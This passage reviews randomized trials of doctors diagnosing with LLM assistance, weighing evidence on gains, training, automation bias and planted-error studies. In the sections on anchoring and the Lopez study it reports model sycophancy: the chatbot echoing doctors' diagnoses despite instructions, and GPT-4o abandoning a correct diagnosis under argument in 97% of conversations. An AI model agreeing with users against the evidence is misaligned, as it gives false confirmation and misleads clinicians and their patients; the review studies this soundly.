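The workflow trial also helps answer the objection that the grid rewards thorough writing. Everett and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, as "clinically actionable" decisions worth four points in all. In the doctor-first group, the AI's opinion raised this score by about 0.6 points, nearly half of the total gain, although these items carry only about a fifth of the marks. In eight cases the doctor went from zero to full marks, which cannot result from typing extra evidence into the grid.

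After doctors saw the AI's opinion, the actionable score rose in 52 of the 146 doctor-first cases and fell in 12, or 8%. That is a better balance than Friedman and colleagues found in 1999, when participants dropped one correct diagnosis for every two they added. Eleven of the 12 falls were of a single point, and two graders had to reconcile their scores only if they differed by more than two points on a whole answer. Some of the falls may therefore be grading noise, as may some of the 23 one-point rises. But a few doctors probably did abandon a better answer after reading the AI's, and Everett and colleagues say that hospitals should weigh how often this happens and how much harm it could do.

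### Whether the redesign made the difference

In the published paper, Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to tailoring the LLM for collaboration rather than to a better underlying model. In their more careful June 2025 preprint, they wrote only that the findings underscored the "potential gains" from tailoring. They also call their results "hypothesis-generating" in the published version, which is hard to reconcile with such a firm statement about the cause.

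Every doctor in the trial used the redesigned chatbot, and the main randomized comparison was between the two orders. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher overall, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6 (P = .22). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the actionable decisions alone, the AI-first group was 8.9% ahead (P = .026). That result deserves less confidence than its P value suggests, because it was secondary and came from a simple test that treats several cases by one doctor as independent.

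The 75% for conventional resources came from the doctor-first group's initial answers, before they had pasted anything into the chatbot. Their rise from 75% to 82% is a before-and-after result, and it has the same weakness as the 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues because no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

The comparison of that 75% with the AI-first group's 85% is stronger, because the researchers assigned doctors to the two groups at random. But the doctors who went first knew they would see the AI's opinion and could revise, so they may have treated their first answers as drafts. This effect was probably small, since 75% is close to the control group's median of 74% in the 2023 trial. The researchers also randomized whole sessions of up to five doctors, while their statistical model accounted for differences between doctors but not between sessions, which tends to make intervals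 too narrow.

There is decent evidence that doctors did better with this chatbot than they would have done with references alone. It is unclear whether the redesign was responsible, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. The only way to attribute the improvement to the new prompt is to compare this trial with one from a year earlier, and more than the prompt had changed in that year.

One difference between the trials was that the doctors in the later one had more experience with LLMs. Everett and colleagues say that 32% of participants in the earlier trial were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs. The 32% evidently includes people who had used an LLM once. The shares who had never used one are 16% and 9%. Weekly use differed more, with 8 of the 50 doctors in the 2023 trial using an LLM every week, compared with 27 of the 70 in the workflow trial. If practice helps,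 these doctors might have done better than the earlier group even with the old chat window.

They had also watched somebody paste in a case and then had to do it themselves, which alone ensured that every doctor saw a full answer to the whole case. The synthesis, the most original part of the design, may have mattered less. It was optional in the AI-first group, which scored at least as well as the doctor-first group, and the model failed to produce it in 10% of the doctor-first cases. However, Siden and colleagues found that doctors in the 2023 trial who pasted in whole cases did no better than those who typed short questions, so pasting is not an obvious explanation either.

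A better model is the least likely explanation. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime, but the model alone had a median of 89.5%, slightly below the 92% in the 2023 trial. Different people graded the two trials, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

Chance may also explain some of the improvement. The AI-first gain of 9.9 points is 8.3 points larger than the gain in the 2023 trial, but by a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. The doctor-first gain is 5.2 points larger than in 2023, with a margin of nearly 7. To find out whether the redesign works, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to ordinary ChatGPT and others to the custom version, and give both groups the same demonstration.

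### Anchoring in both directions

Everett and colleagues varied the order because a doctor can anchor on the AI's opinion as well as on her own. If she reads the AI's answer first, she may never form her own. The researchers suspect that doctors find the AI's advice more persuasive when they see it before finishing their own assessment. Because the AI was usually right, this could explain why the AI-first group did better on the actionable decisions. The trial's data can't confirm this, because doctors in that group didn't write down their own opinions before seeing the AI's.

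Having the doctor go first keeps the model from influencing her analysis, and the researchers expected the prompt to keep her analysis from influencing the model's. But the facilitator saw signs in the transcripts that the prompt didn't work, since the model's analysis often looked a lot like what the doctor had just pasted in.

To measure this, the team sampled 29 cases from each group and counted how many of the doctor's three diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first. For comparison, the researchers checked the same doctors' answers against analyses from the AI-first group, where the model had seen only the vignette, and all three appeared in 3% of cases. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases with the doctor first and 24% with the AI first.

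For diagnoses, the counts were 14 of 29 cases against 1 of 29, a difference far too large to be luck. But the sample came from only two of the six vignettes, and the team decided on the analysis after seeing the transcripts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other cases.

The copying is less surprising given that an LLM generates each word from all the preceding text, including the doctor's answers. Telling it to ignore those answers does not remove them from the text. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which developers can unintentionally reinforce by training models on answers that people like.

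This undermines the idea of a second opinion. When the synthesis marks a diagnosis as proposed by both the doctor and the AI, she will naturally take that as confirmation, but the AI may only be repeating her. Nearly all the doctors in the trial (96% to 97%) agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own lists. In the doctor-first group, some of that confidence came from the AI repeating the doctors' own diagnoses.

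*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a doctor's answer changes the model's. The researchers took 92 answers that doctors gave in the workflow trial. For each, they ran the same prompt on GPT-4o, a later version of the model, 20 times with the doctor's answer and 20 times without it. In 25 of the 92, the doctor had not listed the correct diagnosis. On those cases, the model listed it in 482 of 500 runs (96%) when given only the vignette, and in 306 (61%) when also given the doctor's answer.

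About nine tenths of that loss came from a single vignette, where the figure fell from 90% to 2%. In three of the other four vignettes with such answers, the model listed the right disease every time, whatever the doctor had written. So the effect depends heavily on the case, and it may be worst where the diagnosis is hard to find, which is when a doctor would most want a second opinion.

Lopez and colleagues then tested 21 versions and settings of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, giving each model a list of diagnoses with the correct one removed. GPT-4o had the largest drop, including the correct diagnosis 30 percentage points less often with the list than without it. The average drop was 5 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had almost none. GPT-5 dropped 10 points when it answered immediately but only 2 to 4 when it had more time to reason.

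However, a model that ignores a mistaken doctor may also ignore one who has noticed something important. In another experiment, the researchers argued with the models about their final diagnosis. When a model was right and the researchers argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o switched in 97% of conversations, while the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned first switched in only 6% to 7%. When a model was wrong and the researchers argued for the right disease, GPT-4o always switched, but those versions of GPT-5 did so only about 27% of the time.

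Simple changes can reduce the copying. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a sentence in which the doctor says she is not confident in her reasoning restored GPT-5's accuracy after a misleading list. They also recommend asking the model for its opinion before telling it anything about the doctor's. Software could send the vignette to the model separately and hide the result until the doctor has written her answer, which would keep the two opinions independent until they are compared. Lopez and colleagues warn that the risk of copying returns at that point, because a model has to read both opinions to merge them.

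## Trials with trained doctors and with specialists

Everett and colleagues prepared their doctors with a short demonstration. In Pakistan, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran a trial that admitted only doctors who had already taken a course in using LLMs. Andrew Parsons had concluded from the 2023 trial that doctors probably needed formal training, and the Pakistani trial at first looks like a test of that idea. The team described it in a preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, and the journal *Nature Health* published the results in 2026.

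### Twenty hours of training

According to LUMS, every doctor completed 20 hours of structured training, including how to recognise AI errors. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists a minimum of 10 hours to take part. The training had to include hands-on practice in writing prompts and judging the chatbot's output.

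The practice in writing prompts addresses two explanations for the 2023 result, that doctors wrote poor prompts and that they used the chatbot as a search engine. The practice in judging answers could help doctors catch more errors, but it could also lead them to reject more correct answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a later study by the same group, tested how well trained doctors cope with errors planted in the chatbot's advice.

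The rest of the design closely followed the 2023 trial. The researchers enrolled 60 doctors from several medical institutions and randomly gave half of them GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, in addition to conventional resources. The control group could use anything except an LLM. They therefore couldn't use AI Overviews, the LLM-written summaries that Google now places above its search results. Google had not yet released these to the general public when the 2023 trial ran. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, 15 minutes more than the American doctors had.

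*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), an earlier registration of the trial, describes scoring identical to the 2023 scheme. Graders did not know which group an answer came from. Like Goh and colleagues, the team planned for a difference of 8 percentage points.

According to the preprint, the trial ran from 17 December 2024 to 17 May 2025, but the registry copy kept by Syfrah (2025) shows that the team registered it on 4 January and enrolled the first doctor on 10 January. Recruitment or training may have begun on the December date. Late registration can be a warning sign because it lets researchers choose an outcome after seeing some data, but the scoring scheme for this trial already existed.

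### A gain of 27.5 points

Fifty-eight doctors finished the trial. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% per case, and those without it averaged 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 22.8 to 32.2). This equals about five points on a 19-point grid, more than three times the difference the team had planned to detect.

The chatbot made no clear difference to speed. Doctors took an average of 604 seconds per case with it and 635 without it, and the adjusted difference was six seconds (interval from 68 seconds faster to 55 slower).

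Even after 20 hours of training, doctors using GPT-4o scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone (interval 5.5 to 17.5). Adding the doctors' lead over the control group puts the model about 39 points above that group, so the doctors with the chatbot closed roughly 70% of the gap. In the 2023 trial, doctors with the chatbot closed about a tenth of the corresponding gap.

LUMS also reported that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved "red flags", meaning signs of a dangerous condition, and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. The 31% alone is weak evidence that the doctors contributed something the model lacked, because doctors' scores vary a lot from case to case. With the standard deviation of 16.2 points that Goh and colleagues used in planning, doctors who averaged 11.5 points less than a model whose score never varied would still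 beat it on about 24% of their answers. Qazi's explanation therefore depends on what those cases had in common, and he seems to have looked for that after seeing the scores.

The control group's average score of 42.6% is about 8 points out of 19. A doctor could score 8 by naming three plausible diagnoses (3 points), choosing the best one (2), ordering the right test (2) and earning only one point for evidence. The low average may therefore reflect short answers as well as weak diagnosis. The control group used an average of 635 of the 750 seconds available for each of six cases, so lack of time is an unlikely cause.

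### How much of the gain came from training

Qazi and colleagues concluded that their results underscored "the critical need for AI education". LUMS likewise described training as essential and access to AI tools alone as insufficient. The trial cannot support either statement, because both groups had taken the course. The researchers randomized access to the chatbot, and the effect of training is a different quantity:

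effect of training = gain from the chatbot with training − gain from the chatbot without training

The trained doctors in the Pakistani trial gained 27.5 points from GPT-4o. Nobody measured how much they would have gained without the training. The training added 12.5 points if they would have gained 15 without it, and nothing if they would have gained 27.5.

The Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve than the American control group, whose median score was 74%. Adding 27.5 points to that median would give a score above 100%. The 1.6-point difference in the 2023 trial is therefore a poor estimate of what the Pakistani doctors would have gained from ChatGPT without training. Using it would credit the training with almost the whole gain.

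Part of the difference between the two control groups may come from the test. GPT-4o's score in the Pakistani trial works out at about 83%, compared with 92% for the older GPT-4 in the 2023 American trial. A newer model would not normally do worse, so the Pakistani trial probably had harder cases, stricter graders or a less effective prompt. But GPT-4o scored only about 9 points lower than GPT-4, while the Pakistani control group scored 31 points lower than the American one, so most of the difference probably comes from the doctors or how much they wrote. The Pakistani trial was open to any registered doctor with a basic medical degree, including surgeons and those with only provisional registration, whereas the American doctors all came from the fields closest to the cases.

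Room to improve does not fully explain the difference in results either. If the American doctors had closed 70% of the gap between themselves and GPT-4, they would have gained about 11 points, but the upper limit of the confidence interval in the 2023 trial was 8. Something else must have differed, plausibly training or the doctors' willingness to take advice. A doctor who has little idea what is wrong with a patient has less reason to resist a suggestion, and in the 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, students gained more from the computer than faculty did.

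The redesigned software that some researchers recommend was not necessary for a large gain, since these doctors used a plain chat window.

*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports a larger trial in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, where 249 doctors worked on standardized vignettes with or without GPT-4o. Access to the model significantly improved their performance. This makes it less likely that the benefit was specific to Pakistan, but because the trial had only those two groups, it cannot isolate the effect of training any better than Qazi's could.

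To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomize the training as well as the chatbot, which makes four groups. Such a trial would need to be large. With about 25 doctors in each group, the 2023 trial had a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference between its two groups. The effect of training is a difference between two such differences, so with four groups of 25 its standard error would be about 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points. The margin of error would be nearly 9 points either way, so the trial could detect only a large effect.

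### Kidney specialists and GPT-5

The doctors in the 2023 trial were fairly junior generalists. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a more experienced group on cases from their own field. Three quarters of the 97 participants worked in nephrology, the specialty that treats kidney disease, and nine tenths were in France. Most were fully certified, with a median of 15 years' experience in the control group and 10 in the AI group. About two fifths had never used an LLM.

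The model was GPT-5, set up to reason at length before answering. Doctors in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers. The suggestion was "frozen", meaning the doctors saw a fixed text and did not query the model themselves, so their results did not depend on how well they prompted it or whether they pasted in the whole case. The control group had no AI and, unlike the control group in 2023, no reference works.

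The main measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's first three. It was 37.2% in the control group and 57.5% in the AI group, a difference of 20.3 percentage points (adjusted odds ratio 2.8, interval 1.5 to 5.2). GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors who saw its suggestions scored about halfway between the control group and the model. The difference was similar for first choices, which were correct in 33.0% of cases in the control group and 51.5% in the AI group.

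Before seeing the AI's suggestion, doctors in the AI group had the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases, almost 12 percentage points below the control group. The AI group may have been weaker by chance, or its doctors may have treated their first answers as drafts. The comparison with the control group is therefore a safer measure of the AI's benefit than the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group, though it could understate that benefit if the AI group was weaker.

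This trial also shows whether doctors rejected excellent advice or never received it, which the 2023 scores left open. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor corrected the answer in 85 of them (47.8%) but not in the other 93. Poor prompting cannot explain those 93 failures, because the correct diagnosis was on the screen. Bentegeac and colleagues call this "a failure of uptake".

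That fits Adam Rodman's impression of the 2023 transcripts, although some of the rejections may have been careful judgments that turned out to be wrong. GPT-5 was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, and a doctor who saw an unfamiliar diagnosis could not be sure whether it was correct.

Doctors rarely abandoned a correct answer because of bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues count one such case among 69 initially correct answers. Those 69 seem to be all the answers that the AI group had right at first, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone, so the trial tested the doctors' resistance to bad advice on fewer than 69 answers.

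Participants were unpaid volunteers who could stop at any time. They completed 556 case evaluations, an average of fewer than six each out of a possible ten. The benefit was no smaller among those who finished all ten. It also did not differ significantly with experience, specialty or how often a doctor used LLMs, but the trial was too small to rule out such differences.

The weakest point is that the control group had no references, so any good source of information might have produced part of the 20-point gain. Bentegeac and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for their positive result, along with the difficulty of the cases and the fixed format of the suggestions.

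### A specialized model for rare diseases

A trial of RaDaR, a Chinese model, was a stricter test of what AI adds because both groups had internet access. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built RaDaR by further training an open model on about 49,000 published case reports and 105,000 synthetic cases. RaDaR has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which makes it small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company.

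In January 2026 the team recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals, all working in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology, with a median of four years' experience. Each doctor received five cases from their own field. The researchers took the cases from patients' records at Peking Union Medical College Hospital and cut each record off just before the diagnosis or a decisive test appeared. The doctors first gave a diagnosis from memory. Then they tried the same cases again, half of them with internet search and half with internet search plus RaDaR, which they could use as they liked.

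| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with assistance | 28.0% | 49.4% |

Accuracy was 21.4 percentage points higher with assistance (interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct diagnosis for every five patients. Searching the internet without any AI model raised accuracy by 16.5 points, which suggests how much accuracy the French control group may have lost by having no references. The two groups spent almost the same time per case.

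Chen and colleagues analysed only the 76 doctors who finished, 40 in the control group and 36 in the RaDaR group. They had aimed for 42 in each group, so RaDaR users probably dropped out more often. Leaving out the dropouts can't explain the whole result, though, because the RaDaR group's average would still have been about 42% if six missing users had got every case wrong.

There is no score for RaDaR alone on the trial's 50 cases. On a wider set of 211 cases from the same hospital, the model's first five suggestions included the correct disease 66.9% of the time. Including the correct disease in a list of five is easier than giving the correct final diagnosis, as the doctors had to, so the two percentages don't show how far the doctors fell short of the model.

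Doctors using RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. After each case, doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among incorrect diagnoses, the rating was 4 or 5 in 65.9% of cases with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures mean that doctors were confidently wrong in about a third of all cases with RaDaR and about a fifth with only the internet. Doctors using RaDaR made fewer mistakes overall, but a confident mistake is more dangerous because the doctor is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. Chen and colleagues classed this analysis as exploratory and said that RaDaR would need safeguards against overconfidence before hospitals used it.

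### What changed from trial to trial

Doctors in Pakistan showed large gains after a 20-hour course. There were also large gains in France, where doctors did not have to write prompts, and in the RaDaR trial, where doctors could use the model freely. Long training is therefore not necessary for a large benefit, although it may increase the benefit.

In all three trials, the control group scored far below the 74% of the control group in the 2023 trial. The French nephrologists scored low because their cases were hard, even though they were more experienced than the American internists. A doctor's skill relative to the case and the model seems to matter more than general skill. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review that found a similar pattern, with LLMs outperforming people less often as clinicians' experience and the realism of the task increased.

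The table lists the three trials with the 2023 trial. Percentages can be compared only within a row, because the first two trials measured the diagnostic reasoning score, the nephrology trial measured top-3 accuracy, and the rare-disease trial measured the share of correct final diagnoses.

| Trial | User training | Model | Doctors | Score without AI | Gain with AI (percentage points) | Model alone |
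|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial | None | GPT-4 in a chat window | American generalists, mostly internists | 74% | 1.6 | 92% |
| Pakistan | 20 hours, for both groups | GPT-4o in a chat window | Registered doctors from any field | 42.6% | 27.5 | About 83% |
| Nephrology | No prompting required | GPT-5, fixed suggestions | Mostly kidney specialists in France | 37.2%, with no references | 20.3 | 77.1% |
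| Rare diseases | None reported | RaDaR, used freely | Internists, paediatricians and neurologists | 28.0% | 21.4 | Not reported for these cases |

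## What happens when the chatbot is wrong

In most of the trials so far, a doctor could have raised her score by copying the model's answer without thinking. That would be a bad habit in a hospital, because she would also copy the model's mistakes, even on patients she would have diagnosed correctly herself. But she would gain nothing from the model if she ignored its good advice.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The problem is older than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people in settings such as aviation have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and have acted on its incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites a meta-analysis of older medical software in which wrong advice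 made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and a model is right in 85. Their answers might overlap like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 5 |

Assume that the doctor either adopts the model's answer or keeps her own. The advice can then change the result only in the 35 cases where exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of right advice she accepts in the 25 cases where she was wrong, and *b* the share of wrong advice she accepts in the 10 cases where she was right. With the model's help, the number of cases she gets right is

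70 + 25a − 10b

She does better with the chatbot than alone if 25a is larger than 10b. This condition is easy to meet, since it holds even if she is twice as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice.

To do better than the model, she has to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones, so 10(1 − b) must be larger than 25(1 − a). If she rejects half of the model's ten wrong answers, she has to accept more than 80% of its right ones. Few doctors seem to manage this. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

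| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Suspicious | 40% | 0% | 80 |
| Trusting | 80% | 100% | 80 |
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 85 |
| Discerning | 92% | 30% | 90 |

The suspicious doctor and the trusting doctor both score 80, so the score can't distinguish them. The suspicious doctor never does worse because of the model, but she misdiagnoses 15 patients after it has suggested the right diagnosis. The trusting doctor makes that mistake with only five patients, but she also abandons her own correct diagnosis in ten other cases. Encouraging doctors to rely more on the model would help the suspicious doctor's patients, while the trusting doctor mainly needs to get better at spotting errors.

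### Planted errors

Good models make too few mistakes for a small trial to study. If 44 doctors each diagnose six cases with a model that is right 90% of the time, only about 26 of the 264 answers will involve wrong advice. Some researchers therefore deliberately insert errors into the advice that doctors see.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

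The Pakistani researchers who had tested GPT-4o with trained doctors ran a second trial between 20 June and 15 August 2025, in which they planted errors in the chatbot's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using LLMs, had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They were free to consult conventional resources and prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The registry entry from April 2025, *Trust or Verify?*, sets out the same scoring grid as in the 2023 trial.

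| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the doctors in the second group got good advice on half of their cases. If they did as well on those as the first group did, each planted error lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the top diagnosis score by about 37. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who never looked at the advice could not copy its errors, so scores probably fell even further among those who did.

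However, the trial doesn't show how much of this loss was automation bias. It had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice with right advice, and the gap between them has two parts:

gap = benefit of right advice + harm of wrong advice

A doctor who spotted every planted error and relied on her own judgment would still score lower than a colleague whose chatbot gave the right answer. In the group's earlier trial, trained doctors without a chatbot averaged 42.6% on the same kind of grid. If the new cases were about as hard, the loss of good advice could explain the entire 28 points. The researchers concluded that the errors reduced performance "by inducing automation bias." That is plausible, especially given the mammography results, but this design can't confirm it.

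The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training made them less susceptible, because every participant had taken it. The advice in the trial was also wrong much more often than a doctor would normally see. If a model was wrong in one case out of ten and each error lowered the score on that case by 28 points, the average score would fall by less than three points, and gains from good advice on the other nine cases could easily mask that drop.

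Doctors may not learn to distrust a faulty system just by using it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The physicians struggled to learn that the labels were meaningless, even though they saw enough of the patients' responses to work it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system and counteracting the mental shortcuts that lead them to defer to it. In a 2026 follow-up to the Pakistani trial, researchers tested a remedy based on behavioural nudges, which change how choices are presented without removing any options.

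### Wrong answers with convincing citations

Recording what doctors think before they see any advice is one way to separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer and shows the passages it used. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physician answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own.

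Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. The published counts make it possible to fill in the same kind of table as in the worked example:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when only CORA was right (95% interval 56.9 to 71.4). When only the physician was right, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (interval 51.0 to 78.4) and gave it up in 17 of 48 cases.

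Chanda and colleagues rightly call this reliance "discriminating", since physicians accepted right advice nearly twice as often as wrong advice. But the physicians still didn't outperform CORA, because they caught 31 of its errors and rejected 61 of its right answers. They also seem to have abandoned six right answers of their own that CORA agreed with, possibly by mistake.

The citations made a large difference to what physicians accepted:

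| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting the citations helped physicians more often than it hurt them. When they thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they corrected 93 of their own mistakes and abandoned 15 right answers. Chanda and colleagues reasonably argue, however, that a passage about the right disease that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look as if somebody has checked it.

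The figures on resisting bad advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated its sources more kindly because they already trusted the answer. Chanda and colleagues propose settling this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it. Their study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so part of the overall gain may have come from a second look.

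Doctors in the same specialty can also make the opposite mistake. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied fairly little on the AI, even though they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

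### How the chatbot explains itself

An explanation might help a doctor find the flaw in a wrong answer or make the answer more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of explanation in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

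| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM, in percentage points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, 7.2 points more than the bare diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think this is because radiologists were better able to check the model's reasoning and override its mistakes.

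The last column doesn't support that explanation very well. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses seemed to make them more credulous, perhaps because a list looks complete and leads people to choose from it instead of thinking of something else. This comparison is shaky, because GPT-4 got only four to seven cases wrong in each format, and they weren't the same cases.

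The main weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats. Asking it to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, so radiologists in that group also received better advice. One more right answer out of 20 could add up to five points, a good part of the 7.2-point gap. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice mattered most, and another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may well matter, but the 12.2 points combine the effects of better explanations and better diagnoses.

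Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, particularly when the suggestion came with an explanation. Everett and colleagues had suspected the same of the doctors in their AI-first group.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In all these studies, doctors received advice about a case that somebody else had already written up. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software that gives advice while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o transcribed the conversation and displayed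 possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform.

After adjustment, the doctors' first three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the difference was 9.2 points (interval −1.0 to 20.1). Consultations took about 10% longer with the assistant.

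The assistant also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations without showing the doctor anything. This let Cusacovich and colleagues measure how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI by coincidence. The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. In those cases, doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same first diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = .09).

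Around two thirds of the errors that doctors appeared to take from wrong advice would probably have happened anyway, because cases that mislead a model often mislead doctors too. The same must be true of some of the errors that radiologists appeared to copy from GPT-4, since those figures don't account for errors they would have made without it.

The doctors scored 43.9 points higher with the assistant on the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower on the easiest quarter. The drop on easy cases may reflect chance rather than harm from the assistant, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well doctors did without it. A case on which the unassisted doctors were lucky would count as easy and make the assistant look harmful, and bad luck would have the opposite effect. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

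The main weakness is that doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. The control group in the 2023 trial had UpToDate and Google, so the 12.3 points are not comparable with that trial's 1.6 points. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Two opposite failures in the 2023 trial

Doctors in the 2023 trial gained almost nothing from GPT-4, but a result near zero can have different causes. In the worked example, a doctor who ignores the model gets 70 cases right. A doctor who accepts 40% of its correct advice and all of its wrong advice also gets 70 right, because she corrects ten of her mistakes and makes ten new ones.

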